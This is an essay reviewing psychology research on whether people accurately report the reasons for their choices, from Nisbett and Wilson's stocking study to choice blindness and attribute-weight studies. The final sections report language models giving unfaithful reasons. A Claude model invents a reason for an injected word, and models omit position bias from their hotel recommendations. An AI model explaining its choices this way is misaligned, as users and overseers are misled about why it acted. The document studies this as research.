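In both columns, 20 students say "Tide" with the cue and 10 say it without. But the cue is a but-for cause of "Tide" for 10 students in one column and 15 in the other. Because the totals are the same, the experiment cannot show which column is correct, or which students said "Tide" because of the cue. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask the same student under both conditions, without the student remembering having answered before.

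The students' own reasons may also have been true. In this example, 80 of the 100 students who learned the cue still named another brand, so the cue was rarely enough alone. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have needed both the cue and the memory of a box at home. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues and displays may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people may often have been right that something else was more important.

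### Testing the reasons people gave

To find out whether a stated reason is false, a researcher has to vary what the person named. The psychologist Norman Maier did something close to this in a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to find a different way.

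Most people missed the solution of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord swaying. They typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me". One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the swaying cord, even after persistent questioning.

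Maier also found that twirling a weight on a cord in front of people did not help them solve the problem. When he showed some people this hint before the useful one, the swaying cord, all of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swaying cord had not. This is better evidence of a false reason than anything in the stocking study, because Maier had tested the factor that people named. It isn't quite conclusive, since a hint that is useless alone might still help someone who then sees a cord sway.

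Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors with a film. They showed 90 students a short documentary and, for some of them, ran a power saw in the hall outside. Of the students who heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But the average ratings from all the students who heard it were no lower than those from students who watched without the noise. All those reports could be true only if the noise had raised other ratings enough to cancel the fall, which seems unlikely.

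However, the experimenter had apologized for the conditions and asked students to mark which ratings the noise had affected, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not support their conclusions once demand characteristics are analyzed. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that demand characteristics may have contributed to the results of studies like this one, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

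They claim that people sometimes reverse cause and effect. A separate paper, *The Halo Effect* (1977), fully describes the experiment behind this claim. They showed 118 students an interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who had a fairly strong accent. Half saw him give warm answers about teaching, and the other half saw him give cold ones, such as that he set weekly quizzes because "you can't trust them to do the reading". On an eight-point scale, students' average liking for him was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students also rated his mannerisms and accent much less favourably in the cold version.

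The researchers then asked 34 students whether their liking for the instructor had affected these ratings, and most said no. They asked 56 others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected their liking for him. Those who had seen the cold version tended to say that all three had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students had cause and effect "precisely backwards".

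The experiment shows that the instructor's warmth or coldness changed how students judged his looks. When 34 other students watched the interviews without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so he had not just smiled more in one of them. A silent film could not show whether he had softened his accent. But the evidence that students reversed cause and effect is weaker. The researchers varied how he answered the questions, then measured how much students liked him and how they rated his traits. His cold answers may have made students find his accent irritating, which may then have made them like him less. In that case, the students were right about one step in the process and missed an earlier one. Nisbett and Wilson consider a different possibility, that the accent and the other traits were unattractive to begin with. They accept that students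 who saw the cold version might then be partly right, but point out that those who saw the warm version would be wrong to think the traits had no effect.

### Plausible causes

These experiments and a review of earlier research led Nisbett and Wilson to propose that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people judge which causes would be plausible instead of recalling the process, and they rely on theories picked up mostly from their culture. A guest who says "I liked the people at the party" may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had been there.

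This would explain why shoppers mention the weave of a stocking and deny that its place on the table mattered, and why outside observers often guess the same reasons. It also allows for correct reports. If a stranger hits you, you will correctly say why you dislike him, because the blow is both memorable and a plausible cause. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, even this report comes from a theory about what makes people dislike each other. In a fuller 1978 account of some of the experiments, Wilson and Nisbett concluded that research that relies on people's reports of why they acted may be of little use for finding the causes.

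Smith and Miller replied the same year, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, that the thesis was not falsifiable. If inaccurate reports show that people have no access to their mental processes, but accurate ones show only that their theories happened to fit, then accuracy alone can never count against the thesis. Nisbett and Wilson did address this by proposing to count a report as evidence of access only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. Smith and Miller also objected that the thesis never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows on judgments of a job applicant, and found clear evidence of access in data that the original researchers had interpreted as evidence against it.

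Smith and Miller's remaining complaint was that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that meant people could not observe them. In the halo experiment, the cause was the difference between a warm interview and a cold one, but each student saw only one version. The researchers could compare the two groups, while a student judging the effect of the cold answers had to imagine the warm ones. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm summarizes the inference: people fail to identify what the experimenter manipulated, so "we conclude that they do not understand the causes of their own behavior".

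This objection is weaker against the stocking study, because every shopper could see all four positions and the interviewer asked about position directly. Still, someone who chooses once cannot observe that people in general favour the right.

Smith and Miller recommended asking when, rather than whether, people have access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson's own evidence is consistent with people having access in some situations. They concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them during a decision or warned them beforehand to pay attention to it.

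### Three shoppers with the same answer

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) shows how people could arrive at the same stated reason in different ways. She imagines three shoppers who each choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest.

Sylvia chose the pair because she believed it was the brightest. Her belief was false, but her statement is faithful because it gives the reason she acted on. If the pair's position made it look brighter to her, her statement is also incomplete, since it omits the source of her belief.

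Roberto chose the pair because of its position. The idea that it was the brightest came to him only when he had to explain his choice, and he now sincerely believes it. His reason is post hoc and unfaithful. This is confabulation, which Bortolotti defines as giving an ill-grounded explanation without realizing it is ill-grounded or intending to deceive. Roberto's reason is false, though a confabulated reason can happen to be true.

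Swati also chose the pair because of its position, but she took the question as a request to justify her choice. She offered brightness as a good reason for choosing stockings, without claiming that it caused her choice. Her answer is a poor justification, since all four pairs were equally bright, but it is not a false report of a cause.

Bortolotti thinks most of the real shoppers were probably like Roberto, though she does not rule out that some were like Sylvia or Swati. The choices and explanations that Nisbett and Wilson recorded would look the same in all three cases. Researchers could distinguish Sylvia's case from Roberto's by asking people to rate each pair's brightness before they chose. They could distinguish Roberto's case from Swati's by asking "What made you choose it?" and "What is good about it?" separately. Researchers can also detect reasons that cannot have produced a choice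 by secretly swapping the item a person has chosen, as they do in choice blindness experiments.

### How position could have worked

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have been right. Developing a point they credit to Smith and Miller, they say that position was at most a distal cause, meaning one that acts earlier and through something else. The proximal cause, which triggers the choice itself, may have been a judgment of quality.

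Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. Since the pairs are identical, the shopper prefers each new pair and ends up with the right-most. Newell and Shanks think that this shopper can correctly say the choice was based on quality and correctly deny that position influenced it. They compare the shopper with a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

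This is mediation, in the terms used for the job applicant's career gap, since position affects the order of comparison and the comparison affects the choice. That is a good reason not to call the shoppers' answers false, but it doesn't make them complete, because position would still be a but-for cause. If the interviewer had moved the same pair to the left end, the shopper would have chosen another. Quality also explains less than Newell and Shanks suggest. Each comparison in their example is a tie, and the shopper ends up with the right-most pair only because they resolve ties in favour of the pair examined later. A shopper who switched only for something better would have judged quality just as carefully and kept the left-most pair. If everyone had strictly followed the rule of favouring the later pair in a tie, everyone would have chosen the right-most pair, but only 40% did.

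Position can also affect choices in ways unrelated to quality. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in a mock shop, where the experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms so that they would use the other hand. Participants who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those who used their left hand took 63% from the left-most. If one of them had said "I took the best one", the reason would probably have been false. The stocking shoppers were judging quality, so which hand they reached with may have mattered less, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how position affected their choices.

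The philosopher Louise Antony objects to the choice of task in a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review. Shoppers have no good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs, so any reason the interviewer extracts is likely to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing colour vision in dim light and concluding that people are terrible at judging colours. People might report their reasons accurately when they have them, and guess only when they look for one and find nothing. Her objection is a good reason not to generalize from stockings to careers or marriages. The nightgown results partly answer it, because the nightgowns differed from one another and people still chose the right-most one too often without mentioning its position.

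*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) defends introspection. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and have treated introspection as if it were reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this view, a shopper who fails to report what caused her decision process may still be right about the process itself. She may know that she compared the pairs and felt drawn to the last one. But the interviewer asked why she chose that pair, and she could describe her experience accurately without knowing why it attracted her.

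## Reasons given for choices that were never made

The stocking shoppers explained choices they had really made, so their reasons could have been true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, ruled this out by using a card trick to get people to explain why they had chosen a photograph they had turned down.

An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women, and the participant pointed to the woman they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden behind each photograph a second card showing the other woman. When the participant pointed, the experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered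 the original with a sleeve, so about two seconds later the participant was holding the photograph of the woman they had rejected.

Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The other 118 noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces. Including these late detections, participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps as they happened, but swaps between less similar faces were no easier to spot. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

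Some participants may have noticed the swap and politely kept quiet, but *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) gives good reason to doubt that this was common. In a computer version of the task, people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise or mental effort, when they reported a swap. When they did not report a swap, their pupils behaved as they did on trials without one.

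### Reasons for the wrong face

Participants readily explained choices they had not made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say "I chose her because she had dark hair". Dark hair cannot have attracted them to the woman they picked, since she did not have it. It is hard to believe that they mistook her for dark-haired and chose her for that, although a mistaken belief can explain a choice, as it did for Bortolotti's Sylvia.

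Other reasons were not so clearly false. "She has a nice face" could describe either woman, so a participant who said it after a swap may have been correctly reporting what they liked about the first one. A few reasons fitted only the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues call this "an unquestionable case of truthful report", which seems too strong. The remark shows that the participant remembered something about the original face, but nobody varied the smile to test whether it had affected the choice.

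The researchers then compared explanations from swapped and ordinary trials. Both kinds were about the same length, and independent raters found them equally detailed, emotional and certain. The only clear difference was that people commented on their own choice more often after a swap, for example by questioning their motives, though they did so in only 5% of cases. The researchers suggest that, on a "radical reading", confabulation might be the norm and truthful reporting might be what needs proof.

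The experiment shows that people can give fluent and confident reasons without access to the cause of a choice, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence of such access. It does not show that ordinary reasons are false. Suppose people explain their choice by looking at the photograph in their hand and naming something they like about it. If the photographs were swapped, they will name features of the wrong face, but otherwise they will name features of the face they chose, and those may well be the ones that attracted them.

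On this account, people would infer even their correct reasons rather than remember them, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed. But people may instead use their memory when it is good and rely on the photograph only when it isn't. The participants judged strangers' faces, many of them after only a few seconds' viewing, and their choices had no consequences. The card trick changed what they believed they had chosen but did not measure how much they remembered of the original decision.

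### Weak signals and false feedback

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure this with electrodes on the scalp. Thirty people watched overlapping images of a face and a spiral and freely chose which to concentrate on. The two images faded in and out at the same rate but out of step, so a computer could estimate from the brain signal which one the person was attending to. After five seconds, the computer displayed one of the images as feedback about the person's choice. It displayed the image it had decoded on 75% of trials and the opposite one on the other 25%. Participants, who knew that the feedback was sometimes deceptive, then reported which image they had concentrated on and how confident they were.

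Participants' reports matched the computer's estimate 71% of the time after truthful feedback and 57% after deceptive feedback. The researchers chose the deceptive trials at random, so this difference is good evidence that the feedback changed people's reports. People were also more likely to report the decoded image when the brain signal strongly favoured it.

Deceptive feedback also reversed the usual relation between confidence and accuracy. After truthful feedback, confident reports matched the computer's estimate 80% of the time and unconfident ones 58%. After deceptive feedback, the figures were 46% and 66%. People who went along with the deception were more confident when their brain signal had been weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about their decision with external cues, and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence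 is poor.

The evidence for this last step is weaker because the computer made mistakes. It identified the right image only 78% of the time when the researchers told people which one to watch. A person who ignored the feedback and always reported correctly would disagree with the computer on about 22% of trials. After deceptive feedback, people disagreed with the computer on 43% of trials, so perhaps half of the apparent confabulations were the computer's errors. If the computer made more errors when the signal was weak, the supposedly deceptive feedback on those trials was often true, and people were right to accept it with confidence. The researchers checked practice trials and found that the signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong, but each person had only about 20 practice trials.

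Participants in this study also reported only what they had chosen, not why. The results therefore help explain how someone comes to accept a choice they did not make, but not how they find a reason for it.

### What a false reason does next

A reason that someone makes up after one choice may still affect the next. In Johansson and colleagues' follow-up to the card trick, 40 participants chose between faces, explained some of their choices, and later saw all the same pairs again. They picked the same face the second time in 93% of cases after an ordinary trial, but in only 57% after a swap. When they had not detected the swap, the figure was 44%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

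People might come to like a face because they have looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers had 20 other participants look for ten seconds at a face they had rejected, without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants stayed with their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap in a group that chose and explained without rating the faces. Extra viewing time therefore does not explain the whole effect. But everyone who received a swapped face in these experiments also had to explain the choice, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of believing one had chosen a face from that of giving a reason for the choice.

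*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) did separate them, in two experiments with 372 people in total. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the Swedish state should take over schools from local authorities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to support it. A random half of the participants only read out the statement and their apparent answer, while the others also had to explain why they held that view. Everyone could correct an answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

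Participants answered the same questions again a few minutes later. Where they had accepted an altered answer, their new answer was on the opposite side from their original view in about 70% of cases. A week later, this was still true in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were between 11% and 17%. On the 100-point scale, people who had only confirmed an altered answer initially shifted about 20 points towards it, and people who had explained it shifted about 30. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

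This comparison leaves out the people who corrected their answers, which could bias it. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). The difference may be due to chance, but perhaps having to explain an answer made some people with firm views notice that it was wrong. The people left in that group would then be easier to sway, even if explaining had no effect on them. Across all altered answers, including corrected ones, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, and chance couldn't be ruled out in either experiment.

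A rough calculation suggests that this bias is too small to account for the result. Suppose each group sees 100 altered answers. People who only confirm the answers accept 55 and shift by 20 points on average, while people who explain them accept 45 and shift by 30. Suppose also that explaining never changes attitudes and only leads people to correct ten more answers. If the confirming group did not shift on those ten, its average shift on the other 45 would be about 24 points, so the bias would account for only about 4 points of the 10-point difference. To account for all of it, the confirming group would have had to move an average of 25 points away from the altered answers on those ten, which seems unlikely.

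So giving a reason probably added to the shift, though it is not clear how. In the second experiment, people spent about a minute and a half on average giving their reasons, and those who spent longer explaining an altered answer they had accepted did not shift more. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that an explanation might work partly as a public commitment. If so, the content of the reason may matter less than having stated it to someone.

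The same could happen outside the laboratory. A manager who rejects one applicant because of a career gap, but writes "too little experience" in the letter, might come to believe that reason and then reject the next applicant for inexperience. The stated reason would be unfaithful in the first case and faithful in the second.

### Varying the reason

If false feedback changes a person's attitude by leading them to think of reasons, those reasons are mediators. Suppose an experiment gives some people false feedback and records how many reasons everyone produces. A correlation between the number of reasons and the size of the attitude change would not be enough to show mediation, because people with weak views might both find it easier to argue for the other side and be more likely to change their minds, even if the arguments had no effect on them.

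Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define exactly what such a study would have to measure. Let Y(t, m) be a person's later attitude, where t is 1 if they receive false feedback and 0 if they don't, and m is the reason they give. Let M(1) be the reason they would give after false feedback and M(0) the reason they would give without it. For a person who receives false feedback, the effect that passes through the reason is

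Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

The feedback is the same in both terms, and only the reason changes. Nobody can observe the second term directly, because it is the attitude a person would have if they received false feedback but gave the reason they would have given without it.

Most researchers randomize the first factor and only measure the mediator. In one experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss, people read a news story about an immigrant, reported how anxious they felt, and then gave their views on immigration. The researchers randomized the immigrant's ethnicity and the story's tone, but not the readers' anxiety. Someone who already disliked immigration might be both more anxious and more opposed to it. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator and the outcome each take only two values, such an experiment cannot establish whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative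 without further assumptions.

One experiment can show that feedback leads people to give reasons, and another can show that giving reasons changes attitudes. Together they can still fail to show that feedback changes attitudes by leading people to give reasons, because the two effects may occur in different people. The table shows an invented group of 100 people.

| | 40 people | 60 people | Average over all 100 |
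|---|---|---|---|
| Does false feedback lead them to give a new reason? | Yes | No | 40% do |
| Effect on their attitude if they give one | 5 points away from the false answer | 5 points towards it | 1 point towards it |
| Effect of the feedback through the reason | 5 points away | None | 2 points away |

The first experiment would show that feedback produces reasons, and the second that reasons move people towards the false answer on average. Yet feedback, through the reasons it produces, moves people away from the false answer, because the 60 people whom a reason would persuade never think of one unless an experimenter makes them.

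Imai and colleagues propose designs that combine the two steps. In a parallel design, researchers randomly assign people to one of two experiments. They vary only the feedback in one, and both the feedback and the mediator in the other. They can then compare the results to learn how much of the effect passes through the mediator, but only if changing the mediator has no side effects on the outcome and, for each person, the mediator has the same effect with or without the feedback. The second condition can fail even when researchers can manipulate the mediator directly. In another of their examples, researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair offers of money. The pulses had less effect on decisions about fair offers.

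In a crossover design, each person goes through both conditions. The researchers record the mediator in the first round and hold it at that value in the second while switching the other factor. This gets closest to observing the missing term, but it assumes that the first round has no lasting effect on the second. That would be a poor assumption in studies of stated reasons, since Strandberg and colleagues found effects a week later.

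Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, also warn that experiments on mediators face threats that ordinary experiments mostly do not. Strandberg and colleagues' study illustrates one of them. The researchers varied whether people gave a reason by asking only some of them to explain their answers, which is much better than counting reasons afterwards. But the request may also have made people look at the altered answer for longer or feel committed to it. And since participants came up with their own reasons, the study cannot show whether a different reason would have had a different effect.

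Imai and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot set a mediator directly should randomly encourage people towards one value of it, and draw conclusions only about a subset of people. For example, an experimenter could suggest an economic argument to some participants and a moral one to others. Some would ignore the suggestion, because an experimenter cannot directly control which reason a person adopts.

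### A word the model did not choose

An experimenter can come closer to doing that with a language model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes a test much like the card trick. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer, as if the model had produced it, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

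Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" while the model was processing the text before the inserted word. The model became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. The conversation before the model's answer was the same in both versions, so the answer must have depended on the model's internal activity as well as on the text.

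This is stronger evidence on that point than the brain-signal study, because Rebouillat and colleagues only measured the internal evidence, while Lindsey changed it. It is less clear how the model used that evidence. It may have checked whether it had been planning to say "bread" before the word appeared. Or the added activity may have made "bread" seem a more fitting answer, so that the model judged the word plausible and inferred that it had meant to say it, much as Nisbett and Wilson think people do. Either way, the reason it gave for choosing the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

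## Choosing homes and films: how accurately people report what they weighed

Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested more ordinary decisions, in which people chose a home or a film by comparing features they had some reason to care about.

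In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each pair on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the researchers varied all nine across choices. In a third study, participants chose between real films described by attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and at the end had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report it. Between 235 and 251 people in each study passed the quality checks.

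Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said whether they had used each one.

### Fitting weights to choices

To check these ratings, the researchers had to estimate from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. The usual model gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weighted attributes of each home. Suppose that homes differ only in size and quietness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of a home is then

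V = (weight of size × size) + (weight of quiet × quiet).

People don't always pick the option with the higher value, so the model gives only a probability of choosing home A over home B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B))).

Here k measures how consistently the person picks the better home. The probability of choosing A is 50% when the two homes have equal value, and it approaches 100% as A's value rises further above the other's.

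A hypothetical renter chooses between two homes three times. Home A is always larger by 0.4, while home B is quieter by 0.2 the first time, 0.6 the second and 1.0 the third. The renter picks A, A and then B. The table shows how probable these choices would be under three guesses at the renter's weights, with k set to 10.

| Weights tried | Picks A (B quieter by 0.2) | Picks A (B quieter by 0.6) | Picks B (B quieter by 1.0) | All three choices |
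|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 0.8, quiet 0.4 | 92% | 69% | 69% | 44% |
| Size 0.6, quiet 0.6 | 77% | 23% | 97% | 17% |
| Size 0.4, quiet 0.8 | 50% | 4% | Almost 100% | 2% |

The first guess makes the renter's choices about 22 times as probable as the last guess does, so it fits them much better. Many other guesses would also fit three choices, and far more would fit if there were nine attributes, so each participant had to make 100 choices.

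Some people simplify the weighted sum by choosing on the basis of a single attribute or by giving equal weight to every attribute they care about. They may also consider only which home is better on an attribute, not by how much. Together with the full sum, combinations of these shortcuts give six possible methods, and the researchers estimated how probable each method was for each person. The full sum best described only 40% of participants. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, which may have made people's reports look less accurate than they were. When the researchers tested their procedure on simulated choosers with known weights and methods, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of the choosers.

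### How accurate the reports were

For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, all participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
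| Fully correct method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, and they could score 1 just by naming it. The second row shows that these participants don't account for the whole result. People's knowledge of which attributes they had ignored doesn't fully explain it either, because the correlations were almost as high (0.75, 0.80 and 0.51) when the researchers counted only attributes that people said they had used.

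These figures surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But their average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Participants were therefore much better at reporting which factors they had weighed, and how heavily, than how they had combined those factors. A renter may correctly report caring twice as much about size as about quiet, but wrongly believe that she considered how much larger one home was than the other, when she only noticed which was larger. Her report is accurate about the factors and their relative importance but not faithful about her method.

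The weight correlations also need to be interpreted with care, because they depend on how the researchers combined people's answers. People gave their weights in three formats: a graded scale, a checklist and a single most important attribute. The researchers averaged these answers in the same way as the fitted weights, according to how probable each method was. Someone whose choices pointed to a single attribute could therefore get most of the credit for naming it, even if their graded ratings suggested they had considered several. The researchers say that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

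Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much less favourable conclusion, that people choosing schools did not know how much weight they had given each attribute. In their first study, participants chose 14 times among three high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between people's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

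Part of the gap comes from measurement. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights, and even simulated choosers who followed their stated weights perfectly reached an average correlation of 0.79. Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated a different kind of correlation, testing for each attribute whether people who reported giving it more weight than others also gave it more weight in their choices. Suppose everyone cares a lot about graduation rates and little about test scores, and says so. Each person's reports would closely match their own weights, as in the home studies, but there would be almost no differences between people for the second kind of correlation to detect. The stated weights predicted a different choice from the fitted weights in 16 to 21% of decisions, so even these reports were fairly good guides to what people would choose.

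### What an observer could work out

A participant may report the right weights without having noticed them while choosing. Someone who remembers repeatedly picking the larger home can infer that size mattered, as an outsider could from the same choices. Participants may also rely on general knowledge, such as that most people want a good kitchen.

Morris and colleagues tested this by matching each of 421 new participants with someone from the first home study or the film study. These observers saw the same 100 pairs of options and learned which one the original person had chosen each time. They then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method, and earned more money the more accurate their answers were. The original participants had not received this bonus.

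The observers still did worse. Their estimates correlated with the fitted weights at an average of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. They were also less likely to identify the method correctly. These results meet the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for evidence of access.

The comparison with observers is about how people know their reasons, since the original participants would have been just as accurate about their weights if the observers had also scored 0.80. The observers' score of 0.63 shows how accurate someone can be without access to the mind that made the choices.

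It is less certain that the remaining advantage came from introspection. A participant might know from past experience that she hates small homes, which an observer would not know. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in respects such as age and race. The observers also had to remember 100 of a stranger's choices. Those choices contained the necessary information, since the fitting program used nothing else, so the observers' lower scores partly reflect how hard it is for a person to extract it.

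A stronger test would change how people choose in a way they could not predict, then check whether their reports changed too. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which altered how people weighed attributes in earlier experiments.

### Factors outside the list

Because the researchers set the homes' attributes, the fitted weights are good evidence of what affected people's choices. Participants also gave unusually complete reports, because they graded all nine attributes instead of naming one or two. But these reports covered only the attributes on the researchers' list.

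The researchers did not ask participants whether a home's position influenced their choices. They randomized which home appeared on which side, so a preference for one side would not have distorted the weights, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Someone who chose the right-hand home 65 times out of 100 would have stayed in the study.

These results are therefore compatible with the stocking study. A shopper could know exactly how much she cares about sheerness and still have no idea that she favours the item on the right. The renters probably benefited from a questionnaire that named each attribute, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the stocking shoppers denied the effect of position even when the interviewer named it. Perhaps people accurately report the factors they treated as reasons while choosing, which might include size but not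 position. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when they are not laid out in a table, and that people may avoid noticing or admitting social biases.

The weights also summarize 100 choices without explaining any one of them. The renter with weights of 0.8 for size and 0.4 for quiet is almost certain to choose a home that is both larger and quieter than its rival by 0.5. She would still choose it 88% of the time if the two homes were the same size, and 98% of the time if they were equally quiet. Her weights are right, but on most such occasions neither advantage was a but-for cause of her choice.

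The fitted weights also need not correspond to anything in the renter's head. Someone who usually looked only at size, and occasionally only at quiet, would never weigh one against the other, but the fitted weights would still show that size mattered more. The researchers assume in their models that people kept the same weights and method throughout. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the models add noise, so people's reports are probably more accurate than measured. That is plausible for the weights, but a close match between reported and fitted weights would not show that a person had added anything up.

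### Models trained to hold known weights

Language models can also accurately report which listed attributes they weighed but leave out the effect of an option's position in the list. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models recommend one of five hotels and give a reason. Attributes that affected a model's choices more tended to appear more often in its reasons. The models recommended the first hotel on the list 3.7 percentage points more often than the last, but mentioned position in less than 1% of their reasons.

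With a model, researchers can create the preferences they ask about. Plunkett, Reddy, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights, so the models had to learn them from the choices.

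When the models made new choices for the characters, the weights fitted to those choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50.

This design rules out two explanations that are hard to exclude with people. A model could not have used common sense to work out whether Macbeth wanted high or low ceilings, because the weights were random. The original models' answers were almost unrelated to the new weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models also could not look back at their own choices, which they had made in other conversations.

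Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Similar training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing is harder to rule out for these new characters, because a model may use common sense both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to guess what he would care about.

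The researchers compare the trained models' results with the correlations of about 0.80 in people. The figures look similar, but the models' figures pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice, while the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person.

### Whether the report depends on the preference

Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to choose large condos for him and to say that he values size. The report would then be accurate but would not depend on whatever made the model choose large condos. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem "causal bypassing" and acknowledge that it affects their own experiment. They compare it to the case of a person who has read that people commonly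 use a certain mental shortcut and correctly guesses that they are using the same one.

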